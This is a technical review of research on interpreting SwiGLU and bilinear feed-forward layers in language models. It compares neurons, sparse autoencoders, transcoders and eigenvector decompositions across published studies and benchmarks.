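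Trained models provide good evidence for the corrected reading. In the early and middle layers, p aligns with v much more often than with g, which is why conditional enrichment is the most common of the five classes that write along a direction they read. If the two input vectors played the same role, we would expect p to align with each equally often. But neurons with slightly closed gates still affect the output, so the gate does not simply switch the neuron on or off.

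We can also read g and v as two detectors that must agree, but this reading is useful mainly for neurons that rarely have strong activations of one sign, and we need data to find out which neurons those are. The reading fits the "well" neuron. In general, though, whether g and v agree depends on an arbitrary choice of sign, because negating both v and p turns every agreement into a disagreement without changing the function. Disagreement also doesn't make a neuron inactive, since an open gate with a strongly negative value projection subtracts p as strongly as agreement adds it. In Gemma 3 4B, strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common.

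Reading the neuron as two signed features remains valid if we negate both v and p. The directions g+v and g−v exchange places, and so do the outputs p and −p, so each direction keeps its output and only the labels "positive" and "negative" change. The pairs also stay the same in a bilinear layer, although each input direction loses its sign because the unit responds identically to x and −x. Of the three readings, the two-feature reading is the best supported for strong activations. For weaker activations, the gate-and-value reading is more useful, provided that it includes the reversal of the output's sign at slightly negative gates.

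Neither reading guarantees that a neuron's vectors stand for single concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split individual weight vectors into several directions that each promote a small set of words. They searched near each vector for directions whose effects on the vocabulary had high kurtosis, meaning a strong effect on few words. They did this for the gate vectors of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, and had a language model describe each direction and write texts to match.

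Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of the descriptions passed a test of whether texts matching the description activated the neuron more strongly than neutral texts. Sparse autoencoder features chosen for their similarity to the same gate vector passed 33% to 49% of the time, and a random baseline 17% to 25%. So one gate vector often responds to several concepts, and splitting a neuron by the sign of its activation is unlikely to separate them all. Avrahamy and colleagues analysed the gate because they considered its activation mostly positive. The results on strong activations are a reason to also try their method on g+v and g−v, which combine the gate vector with the value vector they left out.

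## Are individual neurons in SwiGLU models interpretable?

Splitting a gated neuron by the sign of its activation gives two candidate features, but each may have more than one meaning. Partly for this reason, many researchers now study the features of learned dictionaries instead of neurons. Recent work on gated models has reopened the question of whether neurons are interpretable, and researchers disagree partly because "interpretable" can refer to several properties.

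Neurons give a *sparse* account of a behaviour if a few of them are enough to produce it. They are *causally useful* if changing them changes the model's output in the way we expect. They are *stable* if repeating the analysis from a different random start finds the same units. A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to only one thing. A neuron that promotes "Austin" in questions about Texas and also responds to chess openings is not monosemantic, but it could still belong to a small circuit for Texas questions, and removing it could make the model answer them wrongly.

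### The case for dictionaries

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write and grade descriptions of units in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have gated layers. For each unit, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on 40 short text snippets in which the unit was active. A language model then used the description to distinguish snippets that activate the unit from snippets that don't. The 100 activating snippets included ten from each decile of the unit's activations, so a description that fitted only the strongest activations scored badly.

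SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. Counting a neuron as active only when it was among the most active on a token raised the neurons' scores, but they were still significantly lower than those of the SAE features.

The test favors dictionaries in some ways. An SAE feature is exactly zero on nearly all tokens, so it is clear when the feature is active, whereas a SwiGLU neuron is almost never exactly zero. SAEs with more features also scored higher. One of the Llama dictionaries had 262,000 features for a layer with 14,336 neurons, so part of the dictionaries' advantage may come from dividing the same information into narrower features. That is useful if we want narrow features, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses them.

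### How much of the gap comes from weak activations?

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They scored each layer's neurons twice, first with all activations and then with only the ten largest on each token. They also scored the neurons of an untrained network with random weights. These are some of their results for a middle layer of each model, where higher is better.

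| Test | Model | SAE | All neurons | Ten largest | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions | Gemma 2 2B | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Quality of descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Detecting a given property | Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Detecting a given property | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Separating correlated concepts | Gemma 2 2B | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
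| Separating correlated concepts | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Keeping only the ten largest activations closes most of the gap in description quality, which suggests that weak activations make neurons hard to describe. But ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, while the SAEs explain 70% and 59%.

The tests also give high scores to descriptions of random neurons. In Gemma, descriptions of trained neurons score only 0.03 higher. The untrained baseline kept all its neurons, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from keeping ten would also occur without training.

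Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAEs are about equally interpretable, because their differences are mostly smaller than the variation between settings. This holds for the first two tests, but on the third, which checks whether removing a few units can separate concepts such as gender and profession, SAEs score more than four times as high as neurons. Ye and colleagues call this test highly unstable.

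Ye and colleagues' result for the largest activations seems to conflict with that of Paulo and colleagues, who found that restricting neurons in the same way left a significant gap. Dictionary size may explain some of the disagreement, since Ye and colleagues used SAEs with only 16,000 to 32,000 features.

One annotator also judged 50 randomly chosen units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing where they came from. They found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons restricted to the ten largest activations, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoders' lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. On this evidence, most neurons and most SAE features are not interpretable.

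Ye and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when its activation was positive. This leaves out roughly half of the strong activations, and which half is arbitrary because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention.

### Describing every neuron of a model

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations. The descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

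For each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions from the texts with the most extreme activations. A second model then predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations on other texts. The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons.

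A neuron's positive and negative activations often have related meanings. One neuron is strongly negative on texts about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive on phrases such as "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast". We would miss this contrast if we looked at only one sign.

A poor description is weak evidence that a neuron has several meanings, because some neurons look incoherent until someone finds the right hypothesis. The strongest examples for neuron 8883 in layer 31 include a financial notice in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Four of five candidate descriptions scored 0.28 or lower, but the fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

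The scores are weak evidence of how well the descriptions fit ordinary activations, because each test set combined the 20 texts with the most extreme activations and five random ones. Even on these sets, a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variance. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviours they want to explain sometimes depend on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

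### Small circuits in the hidden layer

A neuron's description doesn't tell us whether the model relies on that neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of the benchmark's four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

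A circuit in this experiment is a set of neurons at particular token positions. The researchers replaced the activation of each neuron outside the circuit with its average and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains, ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when they replaced the circuit's activations instead, ideally 0.

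They estimated each neuron's effect on the preference and took the neurons with the largest effects. With integrated gradients, a standard way to make these estimates, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from the coordinates of the layer's output. SAE features did somewhat better than neurons, but estimating the effects with RelP instead closed this gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at every token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The hundredfold difference in circuit size between hidden activations and outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B.

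RelP is designed for gated layers. It treats the fraction of g·x that the gate lets through as a constant, which makes each unit bilinear for a given input. A bilinear unit's activation is quadratic in the input, so multiplying its gradient by the input gives twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product so that the estimated effects add up to the total being explained.

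Many neurons in these circuits also have sensible meanings. In a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4140 in layer 17 is strongly positive on plural nouns in several languages. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on English plural subjects such as "they" and seems to be positive on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". The automatic description of neuron 4140's positive side mentions words for "qualities or categories" and misses the plural-noun pattern, which people found by reading the examples.

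### Changing the neurons in a circuit

The same researchers traced the circuit that answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with large estimated effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Earlier work with learned dictionaries had found the same groups in a different model.

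They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the output changed as the group's meaning suggested. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 usually switched the answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that single neurons can be causally useful. It doesn't show that most neurons in a circuit are, because the researchers picked 23 of the 257 by hand and chose the multiplier for each group. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many token positions. Those neurons may matter to the model, but they don't explain how it handles a particular question.

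### The missing control

One proposed explanation for why hidden activations give smaller circuits than outputs is that the elementwise step gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, which the output lacks. Testing this would require a comparison in which only the axes change.

The hidden layer and its output also differ in size, with 14,336 and 4,096 coordinates respectively, and they sit on different sides of the output matrix. An appendix gives a more detailed analysis of the estimated effects, in which hidden activations have more outliers and their effects are spread more evenly over the model's depth. But the analysis compares them only with the layer outputs, the residual stream and the attention outputs, not with a rotated hidden layer.

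A random rotation of the hidden layer would supply the control:

1. Choose a random rotation R for each layer and describe the hidden vector h by the coordinates of Rh. With P as the output matrix, the layer still writes Ph, because Ph = (PRᵀ)(Rh).
2. Estimate the effect of each rotated coordinate in the same way as for neurons, and keep the coordinates with the largest effects.
3. Replace the other coordinates with their averages, rotate back and run the rest of the model.
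4. Compare the size of the circuit with that of an equally good circuit of neurons.

The rotation does not change a layer's total estimated effect, because that total is the dot product of the change in h with the gradient at h, and rotations preserve dot products. It changes only how the total is divided among the coordinates.

If one neuron carried a layer's entire effect, a random rotation would spread that effect over all 14,336 coordinates. Recovering 90% of it would then take roughly the largest 45% of coordinates, or about 6,400. If the hidden axes were instead arbitrary, circuits found in the rotated basis would be about as small as the original ones.

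Neurons would probably win this comparison, but multiplication makes a few activations large even in an untrained layer, so a win alone wouldn't show that training had aligned neurons with features. To test meaning as well as size, researchers could have a language model describe the rotated coordinates and compare the descriptions' scores with those for neurons. Godfrey and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers, counting the units that matched human concepts before and after rotation. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the hidden layer of a gated language model. The untrained network in Ye and colleagues' study is a different control, because it changes the weights as well as the axes.

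### Transcoders find neurons

Transcoders come closest to providing the missing control because they train only on a layer's inputs and outputs, which don't directly identify its hidden axes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and finds that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons.

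A transcoder feature has an input direction and an output direction. It counts as a neuron feature if its input direction has a high cosine with one of a neuron's effective encoders and its output direction has a high cosine with the same neuron's output vector, allowing for sign. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7. In Gemma 3 4B, a layer has 10,240 neurons (20,480 after splitting by sign) and vectors have 2,560 coordinates, so the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.09. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

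These are the shares in a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active much more often than other features.

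The share of activations that neuron features account for depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.7, it ranges from 10% to 46% in the earlier half of the layers and from 14% to 59% in the later half, where it exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. In two of the transcoders, the share falls with depth instead of rising.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature picks out only some of the contexts in which its neuron is active. It is active about a third as often as the neuron is among the 32 most active neurons.

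This is fairly strong evidence that the hidden axes are special in the later layers. If they were arbitrary, a transcoder would be no more likely to learn them than rotated versions of them. The finding also fits the mathematical result that a SwiGLU layer's function almost always determines its hidden units. But it covers only the units that transcoders copy, and transcoder training favors directions that are active rarely and strongly.

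### Which features come back when training is repeated?

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counts as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair has a feature whose input and output directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding direction of the first. The numbers are in thousands.

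| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

About 90% of neuron features recur at each dictionary size. Other features rarely recur, and only about 1% do in the largest dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary fourfold from 256,000 features adds only about 1,600 recurring features.

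Many of the features that don't recur have barely been learned. Their input directions have a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of neuron features end up almost perpendicular to where they started. When the input directions were instead started at neuron directions, 92% of features had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss. Its training objective therefore leaves most input directions largely undetermined.

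However, the conclusion depends on the type of transcoder. The table describes transcoders that keep the 64 most active features on each token. Another type, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own activation threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. The researchers can't explain these features, which may represent real structure that single neurons don't capture.

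Recurrence across transcoders also doesn't show whether a model's own neurons would recur if the model were retrained, because all of these transcoders imitate the same trained layer, whose neurons are fixed. A second Gemma model trained from a different random start could have different neurons, as Godfrey and colleagues found with the image classifiers they compared.

### Predicting well and reconstructing badly

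*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests whether a few neurons per token can approximate the whole layer. It keeps only the 32 to 128 largest activations on each token, then evaluates how well they reconstruct the layer's output and how much the model's next-token predictions change when the reduced layers replace the originals. KL divergence measures the change in predictions and is zero if they stay the same.

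Without adjustment, neurons did badly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the output, probably because this model rescales the layer's output with an extra normalization. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct the reduced layer's output, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model tested, but a higher reconstruction error. More elaborate corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not affect the model's behaviour.

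The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the linear map was trained to keep predictions close to the original model's, and the paper describes no such tuning for the published transcoders. The map may also make up for some of what the discarded weak activations contributed. But it is the same for every token, so it can't replace information that depends on which weak neurons were active.

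A separate test compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's own. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians is about 0.3. The neuron features alone give about the same figure, and all the other features together give about 0.05. In the later layers, keeping an equal number of neurons matches or beats the whole transcoder. Neurons have an advantage in this test because each one contributes a term to the layer's Jacobian, whereas transcoder features match it only through training.

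Transcoders can still be better for tracing circuits. The researchers scored graphs of influence between units by how much of the model's behaviour passed through the units instead of error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not.

### What neurons miss

The same paper tests whether a single unit can detect a given property of a text, using 113 classification tasks on topics such as sentiment, toxicity and programming languages. Neurons were more accurate on average than learned features in all nine comparisons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single neuron scored 0.883 on average and the best transcoder feature 0.843, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers picked the layer for each task by its score on the test data, which inflates the scores of both methods.

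Transcoder features detected particular pairs of words, such as "social security" or "public health", better than individual neurons did. The test covered 1,500 common pairs in the first six layers. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron scored 0.891 on average and the best transcoder feature 0.988. Eight neurons together scored 0.991, so the information is in the neurons but spread over several of them.

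The difference is starker for the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, which contained the word pair for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and 0% with neurons. A neuron can therefore detect "public health" well in a controlled test even though other text activates it most strongly.

This limitation may come from having too few neurons. A layer with 10,240 neurons can't give each common pair of words its own neuron and also represent everything else. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of 128 small feed-forward layers and so has many more neurons in total. The figure for the neurons in these small layers was 20.1%, close to the 21.7% for a transcoder in Qwen 3 4B and well above the 2.6% for another Qwen transcoder with similar detection scores.

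Neurons are also least useful as features in the early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up almost none of the transcoder's activations in the first layers and more than half from the middle of the model onwards. The researchers suggest that each early neuron has more unrelated meanings, so copying it helps a transcoder less.

### One meaning at the top, several below

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures monosemanticity with a sorting test. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one extra excerpt, and had to decide which unit the extra excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

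This helps to explain how the conflicting results can both be true of the same neurons. Paulo and colleagues sampled from the whole range and found neurons much harder to describe, while Choi and colleagues used the extremes and found descriptions that matched human ones.

In lower layers, a combination of neurons can represent a meaning that no single neuron represents alone. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it has no neuron in layer 22 for that colour alone. It activates three neurons that each have several meanings. Transcoder features in the same layer combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to "red". On the tokens where such a feature is active, a neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. This is one case, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

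A neuron's several meanings are also hard to find by simply reading its weights. Avrahamy and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to a gate vector, described them, removed them and repeated the process. In two layers of Gemma 2 2B, only 10% of the resulting descriptions predicted what activated the neuron, compared with 46% to 47% for their own search method.

Weak activations are hard to interpret, but we could ignore them if the model mostly relies on strong ones. The low KL divergence of the reduced layers supports the idea that it does, at least after the correction. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that many small contributions from slightly closed gates add up to a substantial effect on the residual stream. Such a combined effect may be simple to describe even though no single neuron explains it.

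### Does gating make neurons easier to interpret?

The older view that neurons are polysemantic comes largely from studies of models without gating, so neurons may seem more interpretable now because the architecture changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* speculates that gated layers may let a model represent more features without losing sparsity, but it tests only gated models.

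Ye and colleagues included GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, which have no gating, but these models differ from Gemma and Llama in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of gating. The controlled evidence comes from Abedsoltan and colleagues, who used artificial clustered data. A larger share of gated units than of ReLU units specialised in one cluster, but the specialised SwiGLU units were less likely than the specialised ReLU units to be active mainly on their own cluster.

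For language models, the comparison would need models that differ only in their feed-forward layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues have already trained such a pair, one with SwiGLU and one with ungated GELU, and the two had equal perplexity. Running the description and sorting tests on both would show whether gating makes neurons easier to interpret. The tests should count each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign, and keep the same number of active units per token in both models. Otherwise a difference in scores could come from the counting method rather than the neurons.

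## Are bilinear layers easier or harder to interpret than other layers?

Most of the evidence on individual neurons comes from models with SwiGLU or GeGLU layers. The hidden units of a bilinear layer look less promising to interpret individually, because they are almost never off and their gate and value vectors are interchangeable. But the main argument that bilinear layers are easier to interpret relies on their simple algebra rather than their hidden units, which lets researchers describe the layer in whatever directions they find meaningful.

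### Sums of pairwise interactions

Sharkey worried that a network may represent too many features to list, perhaps exponentially many. The alternative is to understand how a layer builds features from simpler parts, as we can understand a program from its code without looking at every possible run.

This is hard in a ReLU layer because the effect of one input feature can depend on all the others at once. Suppose three features contribute 2, 1 and −4 to a unit's projection. The first two alone give an activation of 3, but adding the third reduces it to 0.

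In a bilinear layer, features interact in pairs. If the input is a sum of features dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, a unit's activation is the sum of aᵢaⱼ(g·dᵢ)(v·dⱼ) over all pairs. A pair contributes the same amount whatever else is in the input, so we can study each pair separately and add up the results. A Swish gate breaks this property because every feature that contributes to g·x can change how much the gate lets through.

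Sharkey also showed that this lets us write a whole one-layer transformer as a sum of paths. Tokens can reach each of the two factors of the product either directly or through attention. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues used these paths to look for what makes a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights matched a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

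Researchers still have to choose the directions in which to describe the layer, a choice Sharkey called "somewhat arbitrary". Sharkey's candidates were the singular vectors of the weight matrices and statistically independent directions in the data, not the hidden units. Pearce and colleagues list a privileged basis among the obstacles to understanding ordinary layers, because it prevents researchers from switching to a basis of features. A bilinear layer's elementwise product also fixes the hidden axes, but we can multiply the product out into the layer tensor and then use any input and output coordinates.

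### Eigenvectors for one output direction

Pearce and colleagues turned this freedom into a method that doesn't use hidden units as its parts:

1. Choose an output direction u that means something, such as the direction that raises the score of the digit 5 in an image classifier.
2. Add up the symmetric matrices S of all hidden units, each multiplied by u·p. The result is the interaction matrix Q, and the layer's output along u is x·Qx.
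3. Compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of Q and its eigenvectors qᵢ, which we can choose to be perpendicular and of length 1. Then x·Qx is exactly the sum of λᵢ(qᵢ·x)² over all eigenvectors.
4. Keep the few terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues. No other matrix of the same rank is closer to Q, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

The eigenvectors depend only on the layer's function. Every version of the two units that compute x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ gives the same Q, so the method avoids the ambiguity of hidden units for a single output. But the eigenvectors are themselves ambiguous when eigenvalues are equal. This Q has the eigenvalues ½, ½, −½ and −½, and we can rotate each pair of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue within their plane without changing Q. If two eigenvalues are only nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

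The eigenvalue sets the sign of each term, so an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, whatever the input. Its term is the same for x and −x, so the eigenvector's own sign is arbitrary. An input that matches only the eigenvector's positive entries or only its negative entries activates it strongly. If an input matches both, their contributions partly cancel.

### Results on images

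The method is easiest to check on image classifiers, where we can display an eigenvector as a picture. Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

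The pictures also showed overfitting. When the researchers trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the model or training anything, they used these eigenvectors to build small input changes that made the model misread digits. These changes hurt accuracy more than the same changes with their pixels shuffled, so the eigenvectors describe something the model uses.

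Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size, which is good evidence that the method gives repeatable results on this task. These similarities don't tell us about the hidden units, because two models with similar functions will have similar top eigenvectors even if their hidden units are completely different.

The researchers also tested the method on a known rule from a public interpretability challenge. A network had to output "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and "false" otherwise. The challenge's own network wasn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. Its interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was enough to perform the task. However, the task suits the method unusually well, because resembling a picture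 or its negative is close to having a large squared projection onto a single direction, which is what one eigenvector computes.

### Results on language

Inside a language model, we need another source of meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders trained on the inputs and outputs of bilinear feed-forward layers. About 30 input features are active on each token, so an output feature depends on at most 465 products of active features (30 squares and 435 pairs).

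Their main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" in place of negative ones. The input features that matter most either mark negation or promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect alone, but one of each together activates the output feature strongly. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue more active than the other. The two eigenvectors together gave a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations.

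This circuit is easier to describe as a product than as a difference of two squares. A quadratic form with one positive and one negative eigenvalue factors into two projections, so the two eigenvectors amount to a single bilinear unit. Given the eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66, the unit's g and v are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.03. Such a unit would multiply something like "negation" by something like "negative sentiment". The paper doesn't report whether the layer has a hidden unit of this kind or spreads the product over many units. The researchers say that they cherry-picked the circuit.

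They then tested many output features in three bilinear models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On tokens where a feature was active, the best single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variance. These correlations also leave out inactive tokens, where they are generally lower.

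The result also depends on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Longer training seems to make the autoencoder's features match the layer's computation better, but this improvement would be hard to detect with the usual quality measures.

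### Where eigenvectors fall short

The eigenvectors for one output have to be perpendicular, so they can't all match features that aren't. For example, a layer could have two inputs and two units that square their projections onto a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), with (a·x)² + (b·x)² as its first output and (a·x)² + 2(b·x)² as its second. The top eigenvector for the first output lies at 27° to a, halfway between a and b, and the one for the second lies at 39°. Neither matches a or b, and they differ from each other although the same two units produce both outputs. No other pair of squared units computes these two outputs, so the function determines a and b. The eigenvector method misses them because it treats each output separately.

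A single eigenvector can also have several meanings. In a one-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to phrases that a verb can follow, such as "love to", and to descriptions of people putting on clothes, where "swim" would begin "swimsuit". They expect sparse inputs to make this common. If each MNIST digit occupied only one quarter of the image, for example, an eigenvector could hold four unrelated patterns, one for each quarter, because no two of them would ever appear together. Neurons in ordinary networks become polysemantic for the same reason.

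The method is also limited because it needs an output direction. For a classifier or the last layer of a model, the directions that raise the scores of particular answers are natural choices. For earlier layers, the researchers relied on sparse autoencoders, whose features depend on the text used to train them. This weakens one of the method's main advantages, that it works from the weights alone.

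Deeper networks are even harder to interpret. In a network of bilinear layers without attention, each eigenvector in one layer can serve as the output direction for the layer below. With 300 dimensions, this gives 90,000 eigenvectors per output after two layers and 27 million after three. Pearce and colleagues don't expect this method to scale to large models without improvements. A discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* raises the same problem for any analysis that multiplies out the polynomials. Three bilinear layers compute a polynomial of degree 8, which can have more than 500 trillion terms with 256 inputs.

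### Nobody has compared eigenvectors with hidden units

Nobody seems to have compared the eigenvectors and hidden units of the same bilinear model. The neuron studies used SwiGLU and GeGLU models, where circuits of about 200 neurons can explain some behaviours. The eigenvector studies didn't describe or score hidden units. So we don't know whether eigenvectors or hidden units are more interpretable.

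It isn't obvious whether bilinear layers are easier to interpret than other layers. In the six-layer model, the layer has 2,048 hidden units and the autoencoder has 2,048 output features. Taking two eigenvectors for each feature gives 4,096 input directions, as many as the layer has gate and value vectors. The hidden units reproduce the layer exactly, while the eigenvectors only approximate it. But explaining one feature takes only two eigenvectors, whereas any of the 2,048 hidden units, which all outputs share, may contribute to it.

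A fair test would therefore have two parts. First, for one output feature at a time, we could count how many hidden units it takes to match the correlation that two eigenvectors achieve. Eigenvectors have an advantage here because they give the best low-rank approximation by construction. If one hidden unit came close, that would be strong evidence that the hidden units are meaningful pieces of the computation. Second, for the whole layer, we could give both methods the same total number of input directions and compare how well they reconstruct the output. In both parts, a language model could write and grade descriptions of the units and the eigenvectors. Rotating the hidden layer wouldn't provide a control for the eigenvectors, because they don't depend on the hidden axes.

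### Decomposing the whole layer at once

Other methods look for structure in the layer tensor without a chosen output. Sharkey suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition, and Pearce and colleagues tried a simple version of it. They flattened each output coordinate's interaction matrix into a row, stacked the rows, and computed the singular value decomposition of the result. Each term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, and its singular value measures its importance. They could then find the eigenvectors of each interaction matrix as before.

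In an MNIST classifier, the most important output direction separated digits with a clear vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. The second separated digits by the direction of their top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues judged the results no more interpretable than the eigenvectors for each digit, though they expect the method to be more useful when there are many possible outputs.

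When the singular values differ, this method gives a definite answer because it requires the output directions to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the interaction matrices. The model's own output directions and interaction matrices need not be perpendicular. In the example with the units a and b, the output vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which aren't perpendicular, so the decomposition can't recover the units.

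To relax the requirement, Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the layer tensor itself, hoping to find interpretable features directly from the weights. The hidden units of a bilinear layer already give a decomposition without this requirement, and for layers of realistic size, the function the layer computes almost always determines those units. If a learned dictionary has more terms than the layer has units, the extra terms allow infinitely many equivalent versions, and the sparsity penalty would determine which one we get. That may be a good way to choose, but the result would partly reflect the penalty.

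### Deeper bilinear networks

Treating a stack of layers as one object can avoid some of the growth in the number of terms. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) does this with χ-nets, networks of bilinear layers between a linear input map and a linear output map. Each layer also receives a constant 1 as input, which lets the network use lower powers of the input as well as the highest.

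Such a network is a tensor network, a set of arrays joined along shared axes, and there are well-developed methods for compressing tensor networks. Their algorithm first changes the coordinates so that every layer except the output map is orthonormal, which moves all the differences in scale to the end of the network. It then works out how much each direction between layers matters to the network's function and removes the least important ones.

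They tested it on a three-layer network that recognises house numbers in photographs with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the directions between layers didn't reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. Analysing the whole network was important because, by one measure, it found only 2 to 13 directions that mattered at each point, while decomposing each layer separately found 83 to 229.

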